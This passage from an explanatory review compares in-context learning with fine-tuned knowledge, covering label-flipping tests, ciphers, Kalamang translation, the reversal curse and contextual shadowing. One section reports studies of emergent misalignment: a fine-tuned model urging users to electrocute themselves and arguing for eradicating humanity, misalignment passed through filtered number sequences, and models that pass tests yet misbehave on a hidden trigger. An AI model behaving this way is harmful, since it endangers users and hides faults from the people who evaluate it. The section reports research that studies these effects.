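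A frozen transformer can therefore make good use of tens of thousands of examples when it is trained only to do that. The early plateaus in language models can't all be due to a basic limit on what a forward pass can learn. Training text is probably a large part of the cause, because it seldom contains a thousand examples of one unfamiliar task in a row. TabPFN's narrow training leaves it unable to do anything except make predictions from tables, and it carries nothing over from one table to the next.

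## Does the model learn something new or recognise something it knew?

Suppose a language model sorts film reviews into positive and negative after seeing a few labelled ones. It may have learnt the task from those examples. But its pretraining data also included many reviews, so it may already have had the ability and used the examples only to identify the task.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate these possibilities. In task recognition, the demonstrations identify a task that the model can already do. In task learning, the model acquires a mapping from inputs to labels that it did not have. A model that only recognises tasks uses the inputs $x_i$ and the labels $y_i$ but ignores which label belongs to which input, so its prediction for a new case $x_\star$ satisfies

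$$p(y \mid x_\star, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_\star, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}).$$

Researchers can therefore tamper with the pairing and see whether the model's answers change.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 demonstrations and replaced every label with a random one from the same set of labels. They tested six models of 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two methods of scoring the answers, on up to 26 datasets. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

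Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The demonstrations seemed to help mainly by showing what sort of text and answer to expect.

With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations whose labels were all wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of demonstrations. In the fourth, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J lost nearly 10% of its performance on classification, though it still did better than with no demonstrations.

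Most of these models were small, and Pan and colleagues showed that size affects the result. They repeated the random-label test on 16 datasets with three families of models. As models grew and demonstrations increased, accuracy stayed about the same with random labels but rose with correct ones, so the largest models were learning something from how inputs were paired with labels that the small ones were not.

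### A flipped label, worked through

Reversing the labels sets recognition and learning directly against each other. Take these demonstrations:

> A joy from start to finish: negative. Dull and far too long: positive. The best cast in years: negative. I wanted my money back: positive. I laughed all the way through:

A model that recognises sentiment analysis and falls back on what it knows will answer "positive", while one that has learnt the mapping in its prompt will answer "negative". The table gives the accuracy each hypothesis predicts for a model that gets 90% of reviews right with normal labels. Accuracy is measured against the true sentiment, except in the last row, where the right answer is the meaningless word assigned to that sentiment.

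| Labels in the demonstrations | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90% | 90% |
| Half of them flipped | 90% | 50% |
| All flipped | 90% | 10% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | 50% | 90% |

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran both kinds of test with 16 demonstrations per label. When they flipped every label, small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, averaged over six tasks, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have given 9.7%, so the result is consistent with the model reversing about 84% of them.

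With "foo" and "bar" as labels, small models lost a lot of accuracy and large ones lost very little. One hard task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions of Google's PaLM with 8 and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing on it, but the version with 540 billion did much better.

A model can get better at learning new mappings while becoming less likely to follow ones that contradict what it knows, so the flipped-label score doesn't measure how well it learns. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, had both effects. The instruction-tuned version of the smallest PaLM beat the original by 9.6 points with meaningless labels, yet none of the tuned models fell below guessing when all the labels were flipped. Similarly, flipped labels only reduced GPT-3 to guessing, but in tests by Pan and colleagues it did as well with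 arbitrary labels as with normal ones after 16 demonstrations.

Flipped labels therefore test whether the demonstrations outweigh a model's prior knowledge, and the outcome depends on the model's training as well as its size. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that even models of 7.5 million parameters became easier to mislead with a consistently wrong rule when their training inputs had contained more demonstrations, though this held only in the bit and string tasks and not in the arithmetic task. Small general-purpose models still seem to follow neither the flipped labels nor their prior knowledge consistently. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that such models matched the flipped labels on 51.6% and 52.6% of items in two sets of film reviews, about what guessing would give.

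There is some evidence that the two abilities also use different parts of the model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies different attention heads for recognition and learning, and disables them separately. For prompts that combine two tasks, such as naming a capital and then transforming a word, the paper suggests that each task has its own learning heads, while the recognition heads keep track of the combination.

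A model that learns to call good films "foo" still relies on the difference between praise and complaint, which it already knew, just as the model in the "pelk" example already knew what floats. Pan and colleagues concede that mapping new labels onto old concepts could count as an advanced form of recognition. Wei and colleagues provide better evidence of new learning in their numerical tests, where large models learnt to separate lists of numbers by a linear rule and the labels were again meaningless. A model could have learnt what a linear rule is during pretraining, but it had to work out from the examples which rule the experimenters had chosen.

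### Ciphers

Label experiments leave the inputs readable, so a model can still recognise them as film reviews. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) instead replaced part of the inputs' vocabulary with other words of similar frequency, so that "love" might become "today" wherever it appeared. The original text can then be recovered in principle. For comparison, the study replaced the same words with a different random word each time, which leaves no consistent mapping to work out. If a model does better with the consistent replacements, the advantage must come from regularities in the prompt.

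The table gives accuracy in percent with 20 demonstrations.

| Dataset | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B, random | Llama 3.1 8B, consistent | Qwen2.5 7B, random | Qwen2.5 7B, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 50% | 58.3 | 63.1 | 69.0 | 73.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 60% | 64.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 77.9 |
| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 30% | 29.7 | 31.9 | 52.8 | 62.3 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 10% | 53.7 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 62.5 |

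Across these and two other models, the consistent cipher did better in 13 of 16 comparisons. On Amazon reviews, its advantage with Llama grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50. These gains are small but hard to explain as recognition.

These results don't show that the model deciphered the text. If "love" always becomes "today", then "today" will appear mostly in positive reviews, and a model can link the two without working out what "today" stands for. Fang and colleagues made this easier by choosing demonstrations that shared replaced words with the test item. They also looked for the original words in the models' intermediate layers and found what they call promising but weak signs of them. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had no larger advantage than the 8-billion one, whereas learning of arbitrary labels clearly improves with size, so the two tests may not measure the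 same thing.

### A language from one book

A well-known demonstration of in-context learning involves translating a language, which requires learning far more than two labels. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. In 2024, Google put a 500-page grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 extra sentences with translations in Gemini 1.5's prompt. Google reported that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.

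Many people took this to mean that the model had read a grammar and learnt a language from it. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, checked which part of the material enabled the model to translate. They split the book into its translated examples, which make up less than a fifth of the text, and its grammatical explanations. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper version of the model, on 100 sentences. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation in characters and words, from 0 to 100.

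| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few examples chosen for each word of the sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 extra sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
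| Whole book, word list and 400 extra sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations added nothing to the examples for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book gave scores 3.6 points higher than its examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the examples came with word-by-word analyses. Aycock and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to vocabulary. Across all their prompts, the share of test words that appeared in the prompt predicted the score well, but prompt length did not. Vocabulary would also explain why the explanations helped even without the examples, since they mention many Kalamang words.

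The fifth row of the table is the strongest evidence against the popular account. For each test sentence, a search picked out examples with similar wording. The resulting prompt was less than a hundredth of the length of the book, but led to better translations into Kalamang than the book did. Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the book's examples. After about an hour on a single graphics processor, it scored 34.2 for translation into Kalamang but only 28.6 for translation into English.

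They also have doubts about the comparison with a person. The original test sets had only 50 short, easy sentences each, and the human learner may have learned more of the language from the test sentences while translating them. The learner, who was not fluent, also rated both the model's translations and their own.

Grammar did help a little in tasks about grammar. Aycock and colleagues wrote a summary of Kalamang's general features, such as its word order, and added it to the examples. When the model had to label the parts of each word, its accuracy was 46.1% with the summary, 45.4% with the examples alone and 40.1% with the whole book. The 0.7-point gain over the examples alone is tiny for a test of 447 words. The summary also improved accuracy by up to 3 points when the model had to pick the original sentence over a version with its words rearranged.

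So the model did learn the meanings of many Kalamang words and a rough idea of how to combine them, which it could hardly have known before. It learned these from examples, much as in the many-shot experiments, and there is no sign that it turned stated rules into correct sentences. The model was a small one from 2024, and the book was written for linguists and would be a poor textbook for anyone. Aycock and colleagues say their results do not show that language models can't understand books in general.

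### Giving old words a new arrangement

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues gave a model familiar words with new relations between them, whereas the Kalamang words were themselves new. The team placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid, then made a list by moving randomly from one word to a neighbouring one. Llama 3.1 8B read the list and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word. Nothing in pretraining makes "apple" a neighbour of "math", so the model could learn the arrangement only from the list.

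They then looked at the activations for each word. To measure how well these matched the grid, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if the words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. It fell as the list grew longer, and when Park and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the words formed a recognisable grid. Shortly after the energy reached its minimum, the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Larger grids needed longer lists before this happened.

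The words' old meanings remained in the model's activations. When the days of the week were arranged in a scrambled circle, the two strongest directions in the activations still represented their usual order, and the third and fourth represented the new circle. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted according to the new circle.

Park and colleagues tested whether the model was simply copying by comparing its accuracy with the chance that a given word had already appeared in the list. The same calculation fits many-shot classification rather well, but it didn't fit here, because the model's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster. This rules out one simple kind of copying, which depends only on whether the word has appeared, but the test doesn't cover induction heads, which also need to have seen the word's neighbours.

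Follow-up work favours a mixture of inferring structure and copying. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used a grid of 36 words and tested the model on five-word walks that it had not seen. After a long context the model preferred valid neighbours, which the paper presents as evidence that it was not relying on copying alone. But such a grid allows only 120 different single steps, and a thousand-word walk would contain nearly all of them, so copying one step at a time could still explain much of this result. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence. They mixed walks from two arrangements and found both represented at once, in separate directions of the activations. Transplanting late-layer activations from one run to another almost completely transferred the preference for one arrangement.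 They conclude that the model infers structure and copies steps in parallel.

### Can the model use its new map?

Someone who learns the layout of a town by walking around it can then give directions. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models can similarly use what they learn in context. They call a representation inert if it is present in the model's activations but does not affect the answer.

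Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters could reliably continue a walk when they had to do so immediately. They did much worse when the walk was part of the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer, even though their maps were just as good. This may be because an induction head works from the current word, which is no longer the last word of the walk once other tokens intervene. If so, the models relied more on copying than their maps suggested.

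In a second task, the models read a walk and then up to ten word pairs that followed a rule, such as "each word goes with the word two rows below it", and had to apply the rule to a new word. They reached about 40% accuracy on a grid of 16 words and did worse on most other versions. Some exceeded 75% when given each word's coordinates in plain text, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The models' activations also reflected the grid less accurately for words in the pairs than for words in the walk.

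Lepori and colleagues then tried GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, which can write out their reasoning before answering. These did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when told the coordinates, and they could usually tell that a walk came from a grid of a certain size. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the experiment shows that a model can absorb the structure of its input without being able to reason with it, which a test of next-word prediction would not reveal.

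### Unfamiliar tasks on a larger scale

Whether all this amounts to learning depends partly on the definition. A standard definition from learning theory, "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, requires that a learner given enough examples will very likely have a small error on new cases. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that in-context learning can meet such a standard efficiently if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks and the new task is one of them. They concluded that in-context learning is then more about identifying the task than learning it. But the assumption nearly guarantees this conclusion, and the theorem has little bearing on tasks outside the mixture.

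De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, also argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but uses experiments to test how far it reaches. His large study varied the models, the wording and style of the prompts, the number of demonstrations, and whether the test cases came from the same distribution as the demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But the models relied on regularities in the prompt, which made them sensitive to shifts in the distribution, and their accuracy differed a lot between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is effective but limited in its ability to generalise to unseen tasks. The differences in accuracy are the most telling result, because a learner that had learned the underlying procedure should find formally similar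 tasks about equally easy.

These tasks are still narrow compared with what a new employee has to learn. *CL-bench* (Dou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 expert-written tasks based on 500 contexts. The tasks require knowledge absent from pretraining and include applying an unfamiliar system of rules, following a procedure and drawing conclusions from data. At launch in February 2026, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them.

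That figure describes the models of early 2026 and is weak evidence about later ones. The scoring is also stricter than the figure suggests. Each task has about 17 separate checks. If an answer has to pass them all, a model that passes each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, will solve only about a quarter of the tasks.

The models had the information they needed but often failed to apply all of it. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined back to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements. Length is probably not the main problem, because the contexts average only about 10,400 tokens. Twelve existing methods for helping models with such material gave little improvement over putting the whole context in the prompt. But we can't tell from the overall score whether a model overlooked one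 of 17 requirements or didn't understand a new system.

### How strong is the evidence for new learning?

The evidence that models learn something new is strong for mappings. Large models can learn arbitrary labels and numerical rules that they could not have learned in pretraining, and the regression networks of Garg and colleagues learned to solve problems that they had not seen in training. Models usually learn a new connection between features they already had.

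There is also good evidence that the model learns vocabulary, but whether it learns grammar is much less certain. A model that starts with practically no Kalamang and then produces recognisable translations has learnt words, even if it did so by matching examples.

The case that models learn something new is weakest for whole systems of concepts. Language models can form an internal map of an arrangement they have just encountered, and by early 2026 the best of them could apply some unfamiliar rule systems. But the open models that formed such maps often couldn't use them for a second purpose, which someone who had understood a new system would normally be able to do. Knowledge that can be used only in the form in which it was presented also leaves later learning little to build on.

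## How does knowledge gained in context differ from knowledge trained into weights?

The models that Lepori and colleagues tested often couldn't use a newly learnt map for a second purpose. Knowledge in the weights can be just as rigid. To compare the two kinds of knowledge, researchers give a model the same information either in its input or through fine-tuning, then ask the same questions.

### A fact and its reverse

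Suppose developers fine-tune a model on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", where both the woman and the film are invented. The model can then answer what Barrington directed, but it usually can't answer who directed *A Journey Through Time*. Berglund and colleagues named this failure the "reversal curse". A good model can answer both questions when the same sentence is in its prompt.

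Write $N$ for the name and $D$ for the description. Fine-tuning on the sentence raises $p(D \mid N)$, the probability of the description after the name. The second question depends on $p(N \mid D)$, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(N \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid N)\,p(N)}{p(D)}$$

Nobody else directed the film, so a consistent reasoner that raised the first probability would also raise the second. But a transformer computes the two in separate forward passes, and the training loss for this sentence includes only the first.

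When the sentence is in the prompt, attention probably links the description back to the name. The description's tokens come after the name and can attend to it, so their cached keys and values can carry information about Barrington. When a later question asks about the film, its tokens attend to the description's tokens and retrieve the name.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, measured this difference in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They used Berglund's set of 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities, in which some celebrities' names always came before their descriptions. They tested the model on these celebrities by giving it the description and scoring four possible names. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after being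 fine-tuned on that dataset.

Before fine-tuning, the model was right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing. Fine-tuning pushed it below that rate because the model learnt to choose names that had come after their descriptions in training, whatever the question.

### Invented animals and syllogisms

Lampinen and colleagues also built datasets from nonsense words, so that the model could not draw on facts from pretraining. One dataset contained a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples. The model then had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context again beat fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin than with the celebrities.

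Another test had 69 examples such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the right conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six statements. Learning in context did much better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still did better than guessing here, perhaps because some valid conclusions also follow familiar word patterns.

The largest dataset described 110 categories in 2,200 short articles. Its structure came from real animals and objects, but nonsense words replaced every noun, adjective and verb. Putting the articles in context worked better than training on them for reworded facts, reversals and syllogisms. It hardly helped when the only fact the articles gave about a category was the larger group it belonged to.

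With fine-tuning alone, models got some reversals right in this dataset. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models could reach these answers through related facts. A model trained on "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may link eagles with birds without reversing the first sentence. The reversal failure is therefore likely to be worst for isolated facts and milder for things that many documents describe from different angles.

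The advantage of context may also depend on the model and the test setup. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with context than with fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered the in-context score considerably. For the largest dataset, the researchers put only an eighth of the articles in the prompt, because longer prompts caused interference. They also scored fixed answers and did not let the model reason in writing. If allowed to do so, a fine-tuned model might list possible directors and check each one in the direction it had learnt.

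### Writing out the inferences before training

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to make inferences in context to improve its training data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the full dataset and asked what followed from each document in combination with the others. Then they fine-tuned on the original data plus these inferences.

Adding this text brought fine-tuning up to about the level of in-context learning on the celebrity reversals, and often above it on the nonsense categories. The text contained no new facts about the invented world, since everything in it followed from the original sentences. So weights can store the reversed fact, but gradient descent learns little from a sentence that states the fact in only one form.

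In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) found the same gap with more realistic material. They wrote 75 imaginary news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events, with five questions about the consequences of each. In one item, mathematicians had defined the "addiplication" of $x$ and $y$ as $(x + y) \cdot y$, and one question was to find the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

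In tests of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, those with at least 3 billion answered well when the news was in the prompt but did poorly after plain fine-tuning on it. The two smallest models struggled even with the news in the prompt.

Park and colleagues tried three kinds of extra training text, all written by the model itself with the news in its context: paraphrases, implications, and questions with answers. Questions and answers worked best. In mathematics and programming, larger models trained on them did almost as well as they did with the news in context, but a gap remained in the other subjects. This training used 1,024 short conversations for every item of news. By contrast, a person who hears about addiplication once can use it straight away, and so can a large model that has the definition in its prompt.

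### When context prevents learning in the weights

In one variation in *New News*, Park and colleagues put the news item at the start of each training example, before the question and answer. This removed almost all the benefit of this extra text, and the model learnt hardly anything it could use later without the news. They call this effect "contextual shadowing".

Training pushes the weights less when the model can already answer from its context. If the model gives the right token probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. Without the news in context, $p$ might be 0.10, which gives a slope of size 0.90. With the news in context, $p$ might be 0.98, which gives a slope of size 0.02, so the example pushes the weights about 45 times less.

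Ordinary documents have this problem too. A textbook defines a term and then uses it for a chapter, so training on the whole chapter may teach the model to look up the definition instead of remembering it. Consistent with this, Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved when they split their expanded documents into single sentences. In-context and in-weights learning compete during training in small networks, as Chen and colleagues also found.

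Fine-tuning can also harm a model's ability to use context. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, there was a point when fine-tuning on the news made the model worse at using the same news in its prompt. The ability often came back with longer training, and the cause is unclear.

### How much each store holds

The two stores also differ enormously in size. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers. In each layer, it keeps 8 keys and 8 values for every token, and each of these is a list of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes a number, one token adds

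$$80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

to the KV cache, where the first 2 counts keys and values and the second is the number of bytes. That is about 0.33 MB a token, or about 328 GB for a million tokens. The weights take up about 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache outgrows them after roughly 427,000 tokens.

Those 140 GB, or 1.12 trillion bits, hold whatever the model kept from about 15 trillion training tokens, which works out to 0.075 bits per token. The cache uses 2.6 million bits per token, about 35 million times as much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this comparison in his 2025 interview with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy more or less agreed, comparing knowledge in the weights to a "hazy recollection" of something read a year ago and the cache to working memory. He said a model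 can describe a well-known book roughly correctly from its weights, but gives much better answers with the chapter in its context.

The factor of 35 million compares storage space, which overstates the difference in information. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify each one. A million tokens of text therefore fit in about 2 MB, and the software can rebuild the 328 GB cache from that text and the weights. The cache saves the model from processing the text again, but it contains no information beyond the text and the weights. Measured by information, the ratio is at most about 230 to 1.

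Even that is probably too high, because many tokens are easy to predict from the ones before. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned whether training compresses text so dramatically if most tokens contain little information. The compression is still severe, because a model can't keep most of the details of 15 trillion tokens in 140 GB, whereas every detail of a prompt can remain available to attention.

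### Does forgetting the details help?

In his 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that the lack of room is partly an advantage, because human learning involves compression, which helps people generalise. He compares the context window to the rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later.

Karpathy had made a related argument in the interview: people are bad at memorising and so have to look for patterns, whereas he thinks language models memorise too well and their knowledge distracts them. For example, he said coding models kept misreading his own unusual program because they had memorised the standard way to write it. He would like to strip out most of the stored facts and leave a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters that looks things up when necessary.

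So Karpathy believes that the weights should hold less, not that moving something into the weights is enough for a model to understand it. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues support that distinction, because their model generalised worse from its weights than from its context. Patel's argument implies the opposite result.

The likely explanation is that fine-tuning on a small dataset involves almost no compression. If the 3,600 celebrity examples averaged 20 tokens each, they would contain 72,000 tokens in total. A model the size of Llama 3 70B would have about 15 million bits of weights per token, which is plenty of room to store each sentence verbatim. Pretraining is different. The small networks of Raventós and colleagues and of Gibson and colleagues learned a general method only when their training data contained very many tasks.

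Those results support the idea that limited room favours general solutions, at least in small networks with simple data. They don't show that training a week of one company's records into a model's weights would make it generalise better. The flexibility of context also depends on pretraining. A model can reverse a sentence in its prompt because its weights already hold general procedures for reading and inference, which it learnt under compression.

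### How far a narrow lesson spreads

Fine-tuning generalised too little with the celebrity facts, but it can also generalise much further than intended. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after being fine-tuned only on insecure computer code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called "emergent misalignment". *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for the eradication of humanity.

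*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. Adding a direction associated with honesty to the model's activations while it ran lowered that share only to between 20.8 and 24.2%.

But the misbehaviour spreads unevenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the planned training data in the model's activations. The further a prompt was from this data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation was −0.73. They averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer with the best fit,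 so the relationship for single prompts is presumably weaker.

The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content either as requests for advice or as programming tasks. The programming versions were much less effective at producing broad misbehaviour, with an average drop of 52.5%.

Text in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour broadly. Li and colleagues found that when a prompt told a model to adopt an evil persona, distance from the fine-tuning data did not affect how harmful its answers were. They take this as evidence that narrow fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil character. However, an explicit instruction is a stronger and more general cue than a set of examples. Afonin and colleagues had already reported in 2025 that narrow harmful examples in the prompt can also cause harmful answers on unrelated subjects, at rates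 that vary widely with the model and the number of examples.

Ranking the two effects by comparing rates from different studies would be a mistake. Domingues and colleagues point out that the usual tests range from fewer than ten questions to about fifty, and that the results depend on which model judges the answers and where the researchers set the thresholds. A model may also look misaligned when fine-tuning has only made it less competent. Two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways. For example, one might deceive users while the other gives dangerous instructions.

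Domingues and colleagues used 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour to compare each model with a control trained on the same prompts but with harmless answers. The control showed almost no increase in misbehaviour, so the harmful answers in training probably caused the change, rather than fine-tuning itself.

Fine-tuning can also pass on a tendency that no reader would notice in the data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then had it generate number sequences and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned.

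### What tests with short inputs can miss

When a tester asks a short question in an otherwise empty context window, the answer depends almost entirely on the weights. Such a test can therefore detect many, but not all, effects of fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues cite models that pass the standard questions after an attempted repair but still misbehave when the context contains a certain trigger.

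A short test can't detect changes that build up during a session. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion of moral dilemmas and safety questions. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. When the researchers gave models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a belief, the models' choices changed in line with their stated beliefs.

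A model that changes its answer after a good argument may be doing what it should, and these figures don't separate that from drift. But they mean that a score measured with an empty context window may not describe the same model after a hundred thousand tokens of conversation. To check, testers would have to repeat their questions at several points in long, realistic sessions. Clearing the window removes a change that came only from the context, whereas a harmful change in the weights affects every user until developers train it out.

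### Flexible and incremental learning in people

Psychologists have long distinguished fast human learning, which works by finding a rule, from slow learning, which works through repeated correction. The two resemble learning in context and learning in weights, respectively. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, give the example of a violinist who may need 10,000 hours to master the violin but can quickly work out how a mandolin is tuned.

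The best order of practice differs too. People tend to learn better from blocks of related examples when a simple rule governs the task, and from mixed examples when there is no simple rule. Russin and colleagues asked whether a single network could show both patterns.

In their first task, items varied in two features, such as the length and angle of a line, with eight values each. One feature determined the category in the rule-like version, while in the "rotated" version the boundary between categories ran diagonally, so both features mattered. The network received 32 of the 64 items, either one category at a time or mixed together.

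A network that could learn only in its weights did better with mixed examples in both versions. When it trained on category A and then category B, it lost much of what it had learnt about A. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which updates for new material overwrite the weights that stored older material.

Russin and colleagues then trained a transformer on many related tasks until it could learn new ones in context. With its weights frozen, the network did better with blocked examples and on the rule-like version of the task. When they also let its weights change, it showed the full human pattern. It solved rule-like tasks in context and made few errors, so its weights hardly changed. In the rotated task, learning in context failed, the errors changed its weights, and mixed practice again worked better than blocked practice.

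A second task tested whether the network could combine what it had learnt. Each coloured animal had a place on a five-by-five grid, with the colour setting one coordinate and the animal the other. The network saw 9 of the 25 combinations. Someone who knows where the blue elephant and the red alligator are can work out where the blue alligator is. The network failed on the unseen combinations when it learnt only in its weights, but succeeded when it learnt in context.

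These small networks did better with blocks, but that is weak evidence about where the human pattern comes from, because Russin and colleagues deliberately trained them on blocked, rule-like tasks. The two language models they tested, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, provide better evidence because they were trained on ordinary text. Both placed unseen animals well, did better with blocks and did poorly on the rotated grid. However, both models are old, and the researchers tested them only in context.

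Presenting similar examples in blocks doesn't always help in-context learning. Grouping examples by label hurt the performance of the many-shot classifiers of Bertsch and colleagues, and catastrophic forgetting can't have been the cause because the weights were frozen. Whether blocks help probably depends on which comparisons they make easy. A row of blue animals shows what "blue" means, but a long run of messages with the same label gives the model no other label to compare.

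The parallel with human learning may be closest in the trade-off between the two kinds of learning. Russin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could keep a rule in working memory learned it quickly but retained it less well, because they made fewer of the errors that drive slow learning. Contextual shadowing in *New News* follows the same logic. But the human brain does both kinds of learning all the time, whereas a deployed language model normally learns only in context.

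### The two kinds of learning side by side

The sizes in the table are for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

| | In context | In the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed | Often a few; hundreds or more for tasks with many labels | Often hundreds to thousands; new facts may need many rewordings |
| Generalisation | Usually better at reversing and combining new facts, but weaker in small models | Poor for isolated facts, much better when training text spells out the inferences; can spread unwanted behaviour widely |
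| Capacity | Every detail of the input, up to the length of the window; 0.33 MB of cache a token | A fixed 140 GB, whatever the amount of training text |
| Cost per use | Rises with length, because each new token attends to the whole cache | No added cost after full fine-tuning |
| Interference | Long or badly ordered input can lower accuracy, but only in that session | New training can overwrite older abilities for every user |
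| Persistence | Ends with the session unless someone saves the text or the cache | Lasts until further training changes it |

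## Can a model improve by its own trial and error within a session?

Lampinen and colleagues' model could draw conclusions from a document in its prompt, but somebody had to put it there. Somebody also had to supply the demonstrations in many-shot prompts and the Kalamang grammar. Much of what people learn at work comes from trying something and seeing what happens. This was the fourth of the five features of learning over time.

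In-context reinforcement learning is improvement by trial, error and reward within the input, with fixed weights. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, and a simple one looks only at the current observation $o_t$. In-context reinforcement learning needs a frozen network that chooses its action $a_t$ by also using $h_{t-1}$, the record of everything it has observed, done and earned so far,

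$$P_\theta(a_t \mid h_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and that earns more as the record gets longer. The bandit and maze networks of 2016 worked this way.

### Why rewards teach less than examples

If the 77 labels in Banking-77 are equally common, a demonstration with the right label supplies $\log_2 77$, or about 6.3 bits. At the start, a model that guesses at random is right about once in 77 tries, so a reward that shows only whether the guess was right supplies about 0.1 bits on average, roughly a sixtieth as much as a label.

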